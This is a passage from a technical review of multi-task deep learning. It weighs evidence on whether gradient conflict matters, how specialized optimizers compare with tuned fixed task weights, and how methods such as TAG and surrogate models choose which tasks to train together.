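A more direct test compared GradDrop with a version that drops gradient entries at random, regardless of sign, at a tuned rate. The random version matched the original on CelebA. It differed only in ignoring conflict between gradients, so GradDrop's handling of conflict can't explain its performance there.

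Kurin and colleagues offer all this as a partial explanation, and they do not rule out settings where equal weights fall short.

### Tracing the whole trade-off

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the weights and asked whether any optimizer could beat the resulting trade-off curve. A network is Pareto optimal if no other network does better on one task without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that such networks achieve.

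In their main experiments, they trained one network to translate English into both French and a second language, which was Chinese, German or Romanian. They used a small network because scarce capacity increases interference between tasks, which should favour the specialized methods. For each language pair, they trained 54 networks with plain summed training, one for each combination of nine sampling rates for French and six learning rates. Sampling a language more often has the same effect on the expected loss as giving it a larger weight. They tuned the learning rate in the same way for MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, RLW and GradNorm (which balances gradient lengths).

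For French with Chinese and French with German, every optimizer's results fell on the curve obtained with fixed weights. The task weights implied by PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL barely changed during most runs, so these methods behaved much like fixed weights. For French with Romanian, which had only about 600,000 examples against 41 million for French, a sampling split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The specialized optimizers ended up close to equal weights and generalized significantly worse.

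On Cityscapes, Xin and colleagues found that all the specialized optimizers did worse than the best fixed weights. The segmentation loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best networks gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. This contradicts the finding of Kurin and colleagues that equal weights were sufficient on the same dataset despite the imbalance. Together, the two papers support the claim that some fixed weighting, properly regularized, does as well as the specialized optimizers, but they don't show that equal weights always do.

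Xin and colleagues also showed how easily tuning can create an apparent improvement. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. When Xin and colleagues shifted such a grid up or down, the standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large as when they changed the random seed. A paper can therefore report small error bars over several seeds and still compare badly tuned methods. Published error rates for plain summed training on CelebA range from 8.71 to 9.99 percent. Xin and colleagues measured 9.23 percent for it, 9.35 percent for PCGrad and 9.53 percent for MGDA.

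Computing separate task gradients slowed the translation experiments from about 12 training steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues used the same time to train a network four times as deep with plain summed training, and results for both languages improved across the whole trade-off curve.

In practice, nine sampling rates cover two tasks reasonably well, but nobody can run a similar grid over 40 tasks. An optimizer that finds a good point on the curve in one run would therefore be useful even if it never got beyond the curve. Xin and colleagues accept this in principle, but they found that which optimizer did best depended on how much each language counted in the final score. *AutoScale* (2025) compromises by using measurements such as gradient cosine and relative gradient length to choose the weights for plain summed training.

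### Adam, and conflict within a single task

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, studied the effect of the basic optimizer, which many comparisons ignore. They began with a two-weight example that Liu and colleagues had used to show the need for a conflict-averse method, CAGrad, because Adam got stuck on the average loss. The original comparison used a learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, only CAGrad reached the minimum from every starting point, and it took up to 57,700 steps. At a rate of 0.1, Adam on the equally weighted losses needed at most 709 steps and CAGrad 802, so Adam's failure in the original comparison depended on the learning rate.

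They then trained networks on Cityscapes and NYUv2 with nine multi-task methods, two architectures and ten learning rates, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD). Across the four combinations of dataset and architecture, Adam produced 42 of the Pareto-optimal networks and SGD produced 7. Equal weights with Adam gave a Pareto-optimal network in three of the four combinations. The ranking of the methods also changed with the optimizer. On Cityscapes with one architecture, CAGrad was best under SGD, but uncertainty weighting, which balances the losses without comparing gradients, was best under Adam.

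One likely reason is that Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a task's loss becomes ten times as large, the average and the square root both grow tenfold in that task's head, so the step stays the same. This doesn't hold for the shared weights, because the gradients of different tasks are added together before Adam rescales them.

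Elich and colleagues also tested whether gradient conflict is specific to multi-task learning. During training, they measured the cosine between gradients on the shared weights, both for two tasks on the same image and for two images on the same task. On Cityscapes, the cosines between tasks stayed within the spread of the cosines between images. On CelebA, the reverse was mostly true. Gradient lengths differed more between tasks than between images in every setting.

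Ordinary single-task training thus works despite many negative cosines between the gradients of individual images. Elich and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with multi-task training is rough. The gradient from a single image is very noisy, and much of the disagreement between images cancels out over a large batch, whereas a consistent conflict between two tasks would not. The experiment is good evidence against treating every negative cosine as a problem to fix, but weaker evidence that conflict between tasks' average gradients is harmless.

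### Trade-offs that no fixed weighting can reach

When every loss is convex, any point on the Pareto front can be reached with some fixed weighting of the losses, so no other optimizer can do better. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and the front can have dents. Suppose only three networks are possible, with losses on two tasks of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). The third is Pareto optimal and the only balanced choice. But no fixed weighting will select it, because the weighted average of its losses is always 6, while one of the other two always has an average of 5 or less.

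In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that such dents occur in networks with one shared linear layer and a linear head for each task, trained on the same inputs for every task with squared error as the loss. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once, and any choice of task weights achieves this. With fewer units, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues analyzed the two extreme cases, a single shared unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

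With a single unit, fixed weights can reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, they can't reach all of it otherwise. No such flips exist for three tasks whose ideal predictions are all negatively correlated, because at least one pair always stays negative. With many unrelated tasks, suitable flips are extremely unlikely to exist. Two tasks need at most one flip, so this result gives no reason to expect fixed weights to fail in two-task experiments such as Xin and colleagues' translation tests.

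Hu and colleagues checked the theory on three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting torques in robot arms. They fitted 100,000 one-unit networks with random task weights. Nearly all did well on one or two tasks but poorly on the rest, while MGDA and a variant found balanced solutions that none of the 100,000 networks reached.

They call the underlying failure "gradient disagreement". The set of achievable losses consists of several curved surfaces, and the term refers to the gradients of the total loss on two surfaces where the surfaces meet, not to conflict between task gradients. Their result concerns which trade-offs exist and does not cover the cosines between task gradients during training. They do not dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments, but they argue that the convex theorem can't explain them.

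This objection matters more for small networks with many unrelated tasks. In Kurin and colleagues' unregularized CelebA run, by contrast, the training losses of all 40 tasks approached their minimum together, so there was almost no trade-off for summed training to miss.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tuned 16 methods by grid search, selected settings on validation data and reported test results. They began with a version of Multi-MNIST in which the network classifies one digit and redraws the other. Most specialized methods clearly beat equal weights here. They chose eight methods for harder tests, including CAGrad, IMTL and Nash-MTL but not PCGrad or MGDA. Another of the eight, FAMO, uses only loss values.

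The advantage disappeared when both tasks were of the same kind. When each task was to redraw a digit, joint training did about 20 percent worse than separate networks, and no specialized method did much better than equal weights. The weights these methods computed stayed close to one half, so the methods were nearly the same as equal weighting.

Gama and Grassi then made Cityscapes harder in stages, comparing equal weights with IMTL. The two performed similarly on the usual two-task version, even with a smaller network. IMTL did better when they added a third task, separating individual objects, and its lead grew when they raised the number of classes from 7 to 19. However, they also found that well-chosen fixed weights could compete with the specialized methods, so the poor results on these harder problems come more from making the weights equal than from keeping them fixed.

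They also measured the average cosine between each task gradient and the mean of all the task gradients. The lower this average was for a problem, the more the specialized methods helped. This is some support for gradient similarity as a diagnostic, but the measure is flawed because it falls as tasks are added. When the gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, it is 0.71 with two tasks and 0.58 with three, although neither case involves any conflict. The number of tasks can't explain the whole ranking, since two-task Multi-MNIST scored lower than two-task Cityscapes, but it may explain part of it.

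Xin and colleagues left the question open for reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning (training without human labels), and supporters of gradient methods now base much of their case on these areas. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, tested PCGrad, CAGrad and FAMO on 50 manipulation and 20 locomotion tasks. They found that conflict mostly affects the critic, the network that estimates future reward, and they consider this the main bottleneck in multi-task learning. But the choice of basic learning algorithm mattered more than the choice of multi-task method. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, found that enlarging a simple baseline, especially its critic, beat more elaborate multi-task architectures with the same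 number of weights. It remains open whether a larger critic would also bring the same benefit as gradient editing.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) applies PCGrad-style projections to the separate reward terms of a single robot task, arguing that summing the rewards hides conflicts between them. For self-supervised learning, *GCond* (2025) combines PCGrad with gradients accumulated over several batches, which should make them less noisy. It reports a 4.5 percent improvement in ImageNet accuracy over baselines.

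Many new papers still do not meet the standard that Xin and colleagues set. *MOON* (2026) compares its optimizer with 13 baselines, but its plain summed training uses equal weights. *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) tunes its own method on the same Cityscapes and NYUv2 images that it reports results on, but leaves standard baselines at their published settings. It also uses a single random seed. We can't tell from gains measured this way whether well-chosen fixed weights would have done as well. By contrast, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) includes benchmarks with little conflict, on which a method that does not edit gradients matched or beat PCGrad, MGDA and Nash-MTL.

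As of late 2026, the critics have the stronger case on standard supervised benchmarks with a few tasks. Equal weights are a poor choice for larger sets of dissimilar tasks, where a specialized optimizer may need less compute than a search for good weights. The question remains open in reinforcement learning because the results depend heavily on how well researchers stabilize the baseline.

### Removing conflict and predicting harm

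Gradient conflict could predict harm even if removing the conflict never helped. Suppose two tasks do badly together because the shared network is too small for both. Their gradients might then conflict throughout training, and their cosine similarity would be a good predictor of the harm. Projecting the gradients would still not help, because it adds no capacity. The remedy would be to use a larger network or to train each task with a different one.

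Specialized optimizers don't always help when joint training does harm. On Gama and Grassi's redrawing tasks, the harm was serious and the optimizers did not reduce it.

Testing whether gradient similarity predicts transfer requires comparing gradient cosines with transfer across many combinations of tasks. Neither Kurin and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues set out to do this, but Royer and colleagues (2023) and Mueller and colleagues came closer.

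## The view that one should measure a task's effect on another's loss

Kurin, Xin and their colleagues took a set of tasks as given and asked how best to train on it. Other researchers ask which tasks to train together, and many of them consider the angle between gradients a poor guide. They argue that a developer who wants to know how much training on task B changes task A's loss should measure that change, or estimate it as directly as the available compute allows. The methods range from training a network on every combination of tasks, which takes the most compute, to taking one step on B and measuring A's loss again, which takes the least.

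### Training every combination

Standley and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 31 possible groups of five tasks on Taskonomy, a dataset of about 4 million indoor images. The tasks were segmentation (assigning each pixel to a class), depth, surface normals (which way each surface faces), keypoints and edges. They did this with a small network and with one about four times as large. They then repeated the larger network's runs with 5 percent of the data, and again with a different set of five tasks.

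The results for edges and segmentation show how unstable transfer can be. Each figure compares a network trained on both tasks with a half-size network trained on only one of them, so that the total computation is the same.

| Effect measured | Small network | Large network | Large network, 5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| On edges, of adding segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |
| On segmentation, of adding edges | +3.1% | 0.0% | −5.6% |

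With the small network, segmentation badly hurt edge detection, while edge detection slightly helped segmentation. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Similarly, surface normal prediction improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks but usually got worse itself.

The table also shows that transfer depends on the network and the amount of data. Across all pairs of the five tasks, the effects in the small network were almost uncorrelated with those in the large one (0.08). Cutting the large network's data to 5 percent changed the pattern less, and the results had a correlation of 0.56 with those on all the data. Some of these differences may be noise between training runs. Standley and colleagues left out error bars because their test set was large, but a large test set does not remove that kind of noise.

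Intuition about which tasks are related was not much help in choosing tasks to train together either. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, yet in the small network they did slightly worse when trained together than when trained separately. The best pair was surface normals and edges.

Standley and colleagues also tried two ways to save computation. First, they stopped training every network early. After one pass through 20 percent of the data, the networks' losses had a correlation of 0.49 with their final losses, and choosing groups at that point cut the computation for training by about 95 percent. Second, they trained only single tasks and pairs, and predicted the losses in larger groups by averaging. For example, the predicted loss of task A in a group with B and C is the mean of its losses with B alone and with C alone. This saved only 45 percent with five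 tasks, but the groups it found were often as good as those from the full search, and otherwise nearly as good.

### Looking one step ahead

Training every pair is still expensive. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called Task Affinity Grouping (TAG) that needs only one training run to choose the groups:

1. Train a single network on all the tasks.
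2. Every ten steps, take a trial step on task B alone, moving only the shared weights.
3. Compute task A's loss at the new weights, using the same batch of examples and leaving A's head unchanged. The affinity of B for A is 1 minus the ratio of the new loss to the old one. Then go back to the original weights.
4. Do this for every ordered pair of tasks and average the results over training.
5. Estimate the effect of a larger group on A by averaging the other members' affinities for A. Search for the groups with the highest total affinity, given a limit on the number of networks.
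6. Train a new network for each group.

A positive affinity means that the step on B lowered A's loss. A task can also be included in a group only to help the other tasks, while another network makes its predictions.

The affinity is closely related to the dot product. Expanding A's loss one term further than the first-order approximation gives

affinity of B for A ≈ [t(a · b) − ½t²(bᵀHb)] / A(w)

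Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, and bᵀHb measures how sharply that loss curves along B's gradient. Unlike the cosine, the affinity depends on the lengths of the gradients, and it falls if the step is long enough to overshoot.

Dividing by A's loss makes the affinity asymmetric. In the same one-weight example, with A(w) = (w − 10)² and B(w) = w², at w = −20 and with t = 0.01, a step on either task lowers the other's loss by about 24. But A's loss is 900 and B's is 400, so the affinity of B for A is 0.026 and the affinity of A for B is 0.059, while the cosine is 1 in both directions.

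Fifty and colleagues define the trial step as plain gradient descent for simplicity. The comparison also works with the update that an optimizer such as Adam would make, and that update can point in a different direction from the gradient.

Even the exact step has a weakness, because it trains on B alone, whereas joint training moves on both tasks at once. In the one-weight example with t = 0.5, a step on B from w = −20 lowers A's loss from 900 to 100, so B looks like an excellent partner. A step on A alone would lower A's loss to 0, but a step on both tasks overshoots and leaves it at 400.

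Fifty and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under certain conditions: if B has a higher affinity for A than C does, the joint step with B lowers A's loss more than the joint step with C. A's loss must be convex, with curvature between α and β in every direction, and the three gradients must have equal lengths. The step size t can be at most 1/β, and the cosine between the gradients of A and C can be at most

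(t/4) × αβ/(β − α) − 1

They call these assumptions fairly mild, but the last one is mild only if the loss has nearly the same curvature in every direction. Even with the largest permitted step, the upper limit on the cosine is above zero only when β is less than 1.25 times α. When β is ten times α, the limit is −0.97, so the theorem applies only if C's gradient opposes A's almost exactly. The evidence for TAG therefore comes from its experiments.

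### How good the groups were

Fifty and colleagues tested TAG on nine of CelebA's face attributes and on the five Taskonomy tasks that Standley and colleagues had used first. They compared it with grouping by gradient cosine, with Standley and colleagues' method of training all pairs, and with the best groups from an exhaustive search. The CelebA figures are error percentages summed over the nine attributes, and the Taskonomy figures are summed test losses.

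| How the groups were chosen | CelebA, 2 groups | CelebA, 3 groups | CelebA, 4 groups | Taskonomy, 2 groups | Taskonomy, 3 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 49.86 | 50.63 | 49.51 | 0.529 | 0.525 |
| TAG | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 | 0.529 | 0.525 |
| Training all pairs | 49.73 | 49.73 | 49.73 | 0.540 | 0.492 |
| Exhaustive search | 49.37 | 48.92 | 48.57 | 0.518 | 0.486 |

A single network for all tasks scored 50.00 on CelebA and 0.594 on Taskonomy. Separate networks scored 49.99 and 0.535. Grouping helped a lot on Taskonomy compared with one shared network. Tripling the size of the shared network only lowered its loss to 0.587. On CelebA, all the differences are small.

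TAG clearly beat gradient cosine similarity in only one of the five comparisons, where the CelebA tasks were split into three groups. About 70 percent of that gap came from a single attribute. On Taskonomy, the two methods chose the same groups. These results support choosing groups carefully, but they are weak evidence that measuring the effect on the loss works better than comparing gradients.

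On CelebA, TAG's improvement over a single network was 36 to 54 percent of the improvement from exhaustive search. The true share is probably higher, because Fifty and colleagues picked the groups for exhaustive search by test error from 511 trained networks, and some of those networks will have looked good by luck.

TAG takes much less compute than training all pairs of tasks. On CelebA, it found its groups 22 times faster. On Taskonomy, it took 2,008 fewer GPU hours, but training all pairs found much better groups when three networks were allowed. Computing the cosines on Taskonomy took 140 GPU hours more than TAG.

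Fifty and colleagues also tested whether TAG could pick the best single partner for each CelebA attribute. Its choices improved accuracy by an average of 1.8 percent over a random partner, compared with 2.9 percent for the best partners. They report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from TAG's choices and those from the best partners, but this falls to 0.63 without one attribute that had a very large gain. For another attribute, TAG chose the worst available partner because all the affinities were nearly equal.

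Affinities also changed during training. Measuring them every ten steps gave groups as good as measuring them at every step, but measuring them only in the first, middle or final quarter of training gave worse groups. It made almost no difference whether the affinities came from training or validation data (the correlation was 0.98). The trial step on B does not use A's labels, so it cannot directly overfit them. A full training run can, and a one-step measurement can't show how much a partner reduces that overfitting over thousands of steps.

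The best groups also depended on the training settings. When Fifty and colleagues took the groups that were best at half the batch size and used them with the normal settings, accuracy was 0.25 to 1.87 percent lower than with the best groups for those settings. For groups chosen at twice the learning rate, it was 1.22 to 3.21 percent lower. No fixed measure of task similarity could account for this dependence on settings.

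### Learning from a sample of combinations

*Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) points out that both these grouping methods consider only a small number of tasks. *DMTG* (2024) criticizes them for inferring how large groups behave from observations of small ones. It proposes learning the groups and training on them in a single run.

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, kept the two stages separate but observed larger groups directly. They trained networks on one target task together with random subsets of many possible source tasks, typically 5 or 10 at a time, and recorded the target's validation loss. They then fitted a linear model that gives each source task a score and predicts the target's loss for a subset by adding its members' scores. A developer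 keeps the sources whose scores fall below a threshold.

The forecast uses no gradients. It also takes much less compute than trying every subset, since the number of networks to train grows roughly in proportion to the number of source tasks. In practice, eight networks per source task were enough.

Li and colleagues tested the forecasts on subsets they had not used to fit the model. For ten target tasks, the forecasts distinguished positive from negative transfer with an average F1-score of 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They report that this is about four times the score of existing approximations, such as averaging pairwise affinities. Over 16 target tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance also averaged 0.8.

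The choice of source tasks had a large effect on a text dataset with 68 automatic labelling rules of varying quality, each treated as a task. Training on all the rules gave 64.1 percent accuracy, selecting rules by TAG's affinities gave 77.5 percent, and selecting them with the linear model gave 81.8 percent.

Adding up scores ignores any interaction between source tasks. A model with a term for every pair could capture them, but it would need far more training runs. The additive model still did well on census data, where each US state was a task and the goal was to predict people's incomes. The sources it selected beat the best pair from an exhaustive search over 1,225 pairs by an average of 1.2 points.

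The main drawback is that every target task needs its own set of training runs. On one text dataset, the procedure took 38 GPU hours, compared with 2 hours for ordinary joint training. Using 40 percent of the data and 20 percent of the usual training time reduced this to 2.9 hours and lowered the final F1-score only from 61.2 to 60.8. As in Standley and colleagues' work, short training runs provided much of the same information as full ones.

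### Estimating the result of fine-tuning

Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, replaced most of those training runs with a calculation. They start from a network trained on all the tasks and estimate what would happen if they fine-tuned it on a subset. As long as fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, the network's output on an example changes almost linearly:

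new output ≈ old output + (gradient of the output) · (change in the weights)

Finding the weights that best fit a subset's labels then becomes a logistic regression, which is fast to solve, with each example's gradient as the input. The gradients had 683,370 entries in the main experiment, so Li and colleagues used a random projection to reduce them to 200 numbers while roughly preserving their dot products. Each subset of tasks needs one small regression instead of a training run. Averaging the estimates from five starting networks makes them more accurate.

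The linear approximation was accurate in their tests. Its squared error was below 3.5 percent of the squared output when fine-tuning moved the weights by up to 10 percent, and 94 percent of the fine-tuned networks they checked stayed within that range.

This method uses gradients but does not compare the directions of two tasks' gradients. It estimates where a whole fine-tuning run would end, whereas the cosine and TAG both describe single steps. Li and colleagues prefer to approximate the outcome of joint training directly because they consider gradient similarity too noisy.

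On a social network with 100 tasks, each of which was to identify the members of one community, the reported errors and savings were as follows:

| Affinity | Error | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| From pairs of tasks | 5.7% | 45 times |
| From random groups of 10 tasks | 2.7% | 33 times |

On a larger network with 500 tasks, the estimates took 112 GPU hours instead of more than 8,000, with an error within 5 percent.

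The errors are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues divide the squared distance between the estimated and true affinities by the squared size of the true ones. An error of 2.7 percent therefore means a typical deviation of about 16 percent, the square root of 0.027. The affinities also measure a task's performance with given partners, not its gain over training alone. If a task performs about equally well with most partners, the estimates can all be close to the true values and still rank the partners badly.

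The groups themselves are better evidence. When Li and colleagues grouped 100 instructions for fine-tuning the language model T5-Base, their method performed about as well as the best alternative while using 48 times less computation and about 11 times fewer GPU hours.

Later work extends the approach to larger language models. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) notes that many of these models don't need the first stage, training on all the tasks. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses first-order estimates to group tasks, then trains small add-on modules for each group and combines their outputs. If the pretrained weights are a good enough starting point, a developer can estimate affinities before any joint training.

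### Whether both tasks need the same examples

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, offer a different explanation for the cosine's mixed record. They argue that the cosine shows how tasks are related only if both gradients are computed on the same examples. If the examples differ, it may reflect differences in the data.

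They tested this on molecules, where laboratories often measure different properties on different compounds. They trained a network on several properties at once and averaged the cosines between task gradients over the last fifth of training. They compared these cosines with the correlations between the tasks' labels. In SIDER, which lists 27 types of side effect for 1,427 drugs, every drug has a label for every task. Across the 351 pairs of tasks, the gradient cosines and label correlations correlated at 0.94.

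Zhang and Cheng then removed labels at random to reduce the overlap between the two tasks. Overlap is the number of molecules labeled for both tasks divided by the number labeled for at least one.

| Overlap | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

They conclude that the cosine is unreliable below 30 percent overlap and recommend at least 40 percent. They describe this as an experiment on SIDER, but the correlation at full overlap is 0.79 instead of 0.94, and the results cover 66 task pairs instead of 351. They do not explain either difference.

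A bigger problem is that label correlation does not measure transfer. A developer who has both sets of labels can compute their correlation without training a network. Removing shared molecules also makes the label correlation less accurate, because Zhang and Cheng compute it from those molecules. They estimate that this inaccuracy accounts for half of the decline. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two causes, and that the threshold may differ outside chemistry.

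They also present a proof that gradients from separate examples contain no information about how tasks are related. This can't be true in general. Two random halves of a large dataset share no examples, but early in training their average gradients will be almost identical. Training on one half will then help with the other, as in Mueller and colleagues' FashionMNIST test. The first-order expansion requires both gradients to be computed at the same weights, but they don't have to be computed on the same examples.

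Zhang and Cheng compared the gradient cosine with actual transfer once, on Tox21, a set of 12 toxicity tests. They trained networks on single tasks and on all 66 pairs, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the cosine and the benefit of joint training. This is encouraging evidence that the cosine predicts transfer, but they ran the comparison only at full overlap, so it doesn't show whether overlap matters for the prediction. Missing overlap also can't explain the mixed results on image benchmarks such as Cityscapes and CelebA, where the tasks share their images.

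### Choosing which tasks share adapters

Gradient similarity can also help developers decide which tasks should share which parts of a network. In *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation*, Gangwar, Rangi and colleagues (2026) used it to assign adapters to tasks. Adapters are small sets of weights added to a pretrained network and trained while most or all of the original weights stay fixed. All tasks share adapters in the early layers, only similar tasks share them in later layers, and each task has its own in the last layers.

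Gangwar and colleagues measure similarity at the pretrained weights, after training only the task heads. They take the gradients of one example from each task, which can be different images. They divide each entry by the sum of the two gradients' magnitudes at that entry, which limits the influence of weights with unusually large gradients. They then compute the cosine between the scaled gradients and average it over many pairs of examples.

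They tested this on four tasks using PASCAL photographs and on the three NYUv2 tasks. To see whether the similarities mattered, they also swapped two tasks so that less similar ones shared adapters. The figures are average changes in performance relative to fully fine-tuning a separate network for each task. Within each dataset, every arrangement trains the same number of weights.

| Adapters | PASCAL | NYUv2 |
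|---|---|---|
| Shared by all tasks | +1.36% | −1.54% |
| Separate for each task | +3.36% | −0.63% |
| Shared by similar tasks | +3.97% | −0.12% |
| Shared by less similar tasks | +3.14% | −0.90% |

On both datasets, sharing between similar tasks was better than no sharing, and sharing between less similar tasks was worse. Grouping tasks by cosine similarity therefore gave the better of the two arrangements each time. Gangwar and colleagues tried only one swap per dataset and did not compare their groups with groups chosen by TAG, so it is unclear whether measuring the effect on each task's loss would have produced a better arrangement.

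## Does measured similarity forecast which tasks help each other?

Choosing which tasks to train together by gradient similarity assumes that tasks with more similar gradients will perform better together on held-out data. One can test this by training a task with many different partners and checking whether partners with more similar gradients give better results. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 made such comparisons, and most found a weak link or none. However, they compared different things, and some of their negative results have little bearing on the choice of partners.

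### Changing a task's partners

Mueller and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests on CIFAR-100. Each of its 20 tasks is to sort images from one broad category, such as aquatic mammals, into five classes. They picked three target tasks and trained each with random partners, in sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. On every pass through the data, they computed the cosine between the target's gradient and the summed gradient of all tasks in the set at the current shared weights, and averaged it over 200 random batches.

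They compared these averages with three properties of the target's loss:

- Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly.
- Gradient covariance is how much the gradients of individual examples differ from their average.
- Fisher information is, roughly, the average squared length of the gradients when the labels come from the network's own predictions. They measured it early in training.

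Research on single-task networks had linked high sharpness, covariance and Fisher information to poor generalization. In the joint networks, all three rose as the cosine fell, so low similarity appeared to go with worse optimization. But the cosine had "very little correlation" with the target's accuracy on test images. For the Fish task, the set with the lowest cosine gave the highest accuracy, even though it also had the highest values on all three measures.

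Like Gama and Grassi's average cosine, the measure falls as tasks are added, even if none of them conflict. If the tasks' gradients were equally long and at right angles to one another, it would drop from 0.71 for 2 tasks to 0.22 for 20. A larger set may also help by giving the encoder more images to learn from, since each CIFAR-100 task has only a few thousand. The fish task gained 3.49 points of accuracy from training with all 19 other tasks, so its best set may have had the lowest cosine only because it was large.

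The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low cosine with the joint gradient need not harm a task, but weaker evidence about how to choose between two sets of partner tasks of the same size.

### Counting conflicts during training

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, counted gradient conflicts instead of averaging cosines. They trained networks with equal task weights on CelebA's 40 face attributes, several Taskonomy tasks and DomainNet. For each pass through the data, they recorded the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine. DomainNet has about 410,000 training images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. Each style has the same 345 classes and counts as a task.

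Networks with a very high share of gradient conflicts usually performed poorly, but many of them were at the start of training, when any network performs poorly. At lower levels, the share of conflicts had no clear relation to performance. On CelebA, the share rose towards the end of training, as expected near a minimum of the summed loss, without harming the final network.

Network size had a large effect on transfer. For example, training on photographs and sketches together hurt performance in small networks but improved it in larger ones. But network size had little effect on the share of conflicting gradients, which depended much more on the learning rate. On Taskonomy, changing the learning rate produced 9 to 28 times as much variance in this share as changing the network's width or depth did. The share of conflicting gradients therefore can't forecast how transfer changes with network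 size.

The counts did identify one difficult task: Quickdraw, the style made up of quick drawings. It differed from the other styles in both its conflicts and its results under joint training, in networks of every size. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, also found Quickdraw to be a problem when they trained it with other styles from the same dataset and varied the weight on the other styles' loss. Quickdraw did worse than when trained alone at every weight they tried, whereas Painting improved at small weights and got worse at large ones.

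This supports gradient similarity as a predictor, but it concerns only one task. A developer could also have guessed without computing gradients that doodles would combine badly with photographs.

### Noise in the measured cosine

Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that comes very close to the first-order expansion. They trained a network on Painting alone for 25,000 steps. From those same weights, they took a single step on each of many different batches of images, using a weighted sum of the target gradient and the gradient of the auxiliary styles. They compared the accuracy on Painting's validation images after each step with the accuracy after a step on the target gradient alone. They did the same for Quickdraw.

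The gain from adding the auxiliary gradient did not correlate strongly with its cosine similarity to the main task's gradient. Adding it could even do more harm when the two gradients agreed closely. Most of the cosines were near zero, and strong agreement or conflict was rare.

This result does not directly refute the expansion. Each experiment used the same tasks and starting weights, so the cosine varied only because the batches did. To first order, the auxiliary gradient's effect on the validation loss depends on its dot product with the target's gradient on the validation data. The target's gradient from a small training batch (48 images in the main training runs) is a poor substitute for that validation gradient. After 25,000 steps on Painting, the average training gradient has probably become small, so much of a single batch's gradient is noise. When the two batch gradients do agree,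 adding the second mainly makes the step longer, and a longer step can overshoot.

The result is therefore a good reason to avoid rules that decide from one batch whether to use an auxiliary gradient, such as Du and colleagues' cosine rule. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on NYUv2, that rule improved on separate networks by only 0.09 percent on average, compared with 0.30 percent for equal weights. But the one-step experiment can't show whether partners with higher average cosines are better partners, because it used the same partner throughout.

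*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) found cosines near zero together with much larger harm. The dataset had 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness and 840 of whether an alloy can form a glass. Kang trained a small network on all three tasks with five random seeds and computed the cosines between the tasks' gradients at every training step. The average cosine was −0.0002 for resistivity and hardness, and 0.002 for each of the other two pairs.

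To first order, tasks whose gradients are at right angles should neither help nor harm each other. But joint training lowered the share of variance that the predictions explained (R²) from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness. For the third task, joint training raised the share of glass-forming alloys that the network found from 61.7 to 67.0 percent, and a variant that learned how strongly to connect the tasks raised it to 72.2 percent. Kang attributes this gain partly to regularization by the other tasks, but the networks may just have classified alloys as glass-forming more often. The AUC, which does not depend on the classification threshold, fell from 0.923 to 0.905 with ordinary joint training and to 0.912 with the variant.

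Noise could explain much of the near-zero average. Training used batches of 32, and only 560 of the 37,818 training samples had hardness labels. If the batches were drawn at random from the pooled data, every two batches contained about one hardness sample on average. A gradient from one or two samples is likely to be almost at right angles to any other gradient, even if the tasks are closely related.

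Kang's abstract also mentions gradients misaligned by 66 to 75 degrees. These are angles between the derivatives of two simple formulas for how properties depend on composition, not between the network's gradients. Their cosines, about 0.40 to 0.25, would count as agreement between tasks.

### A test with less noise

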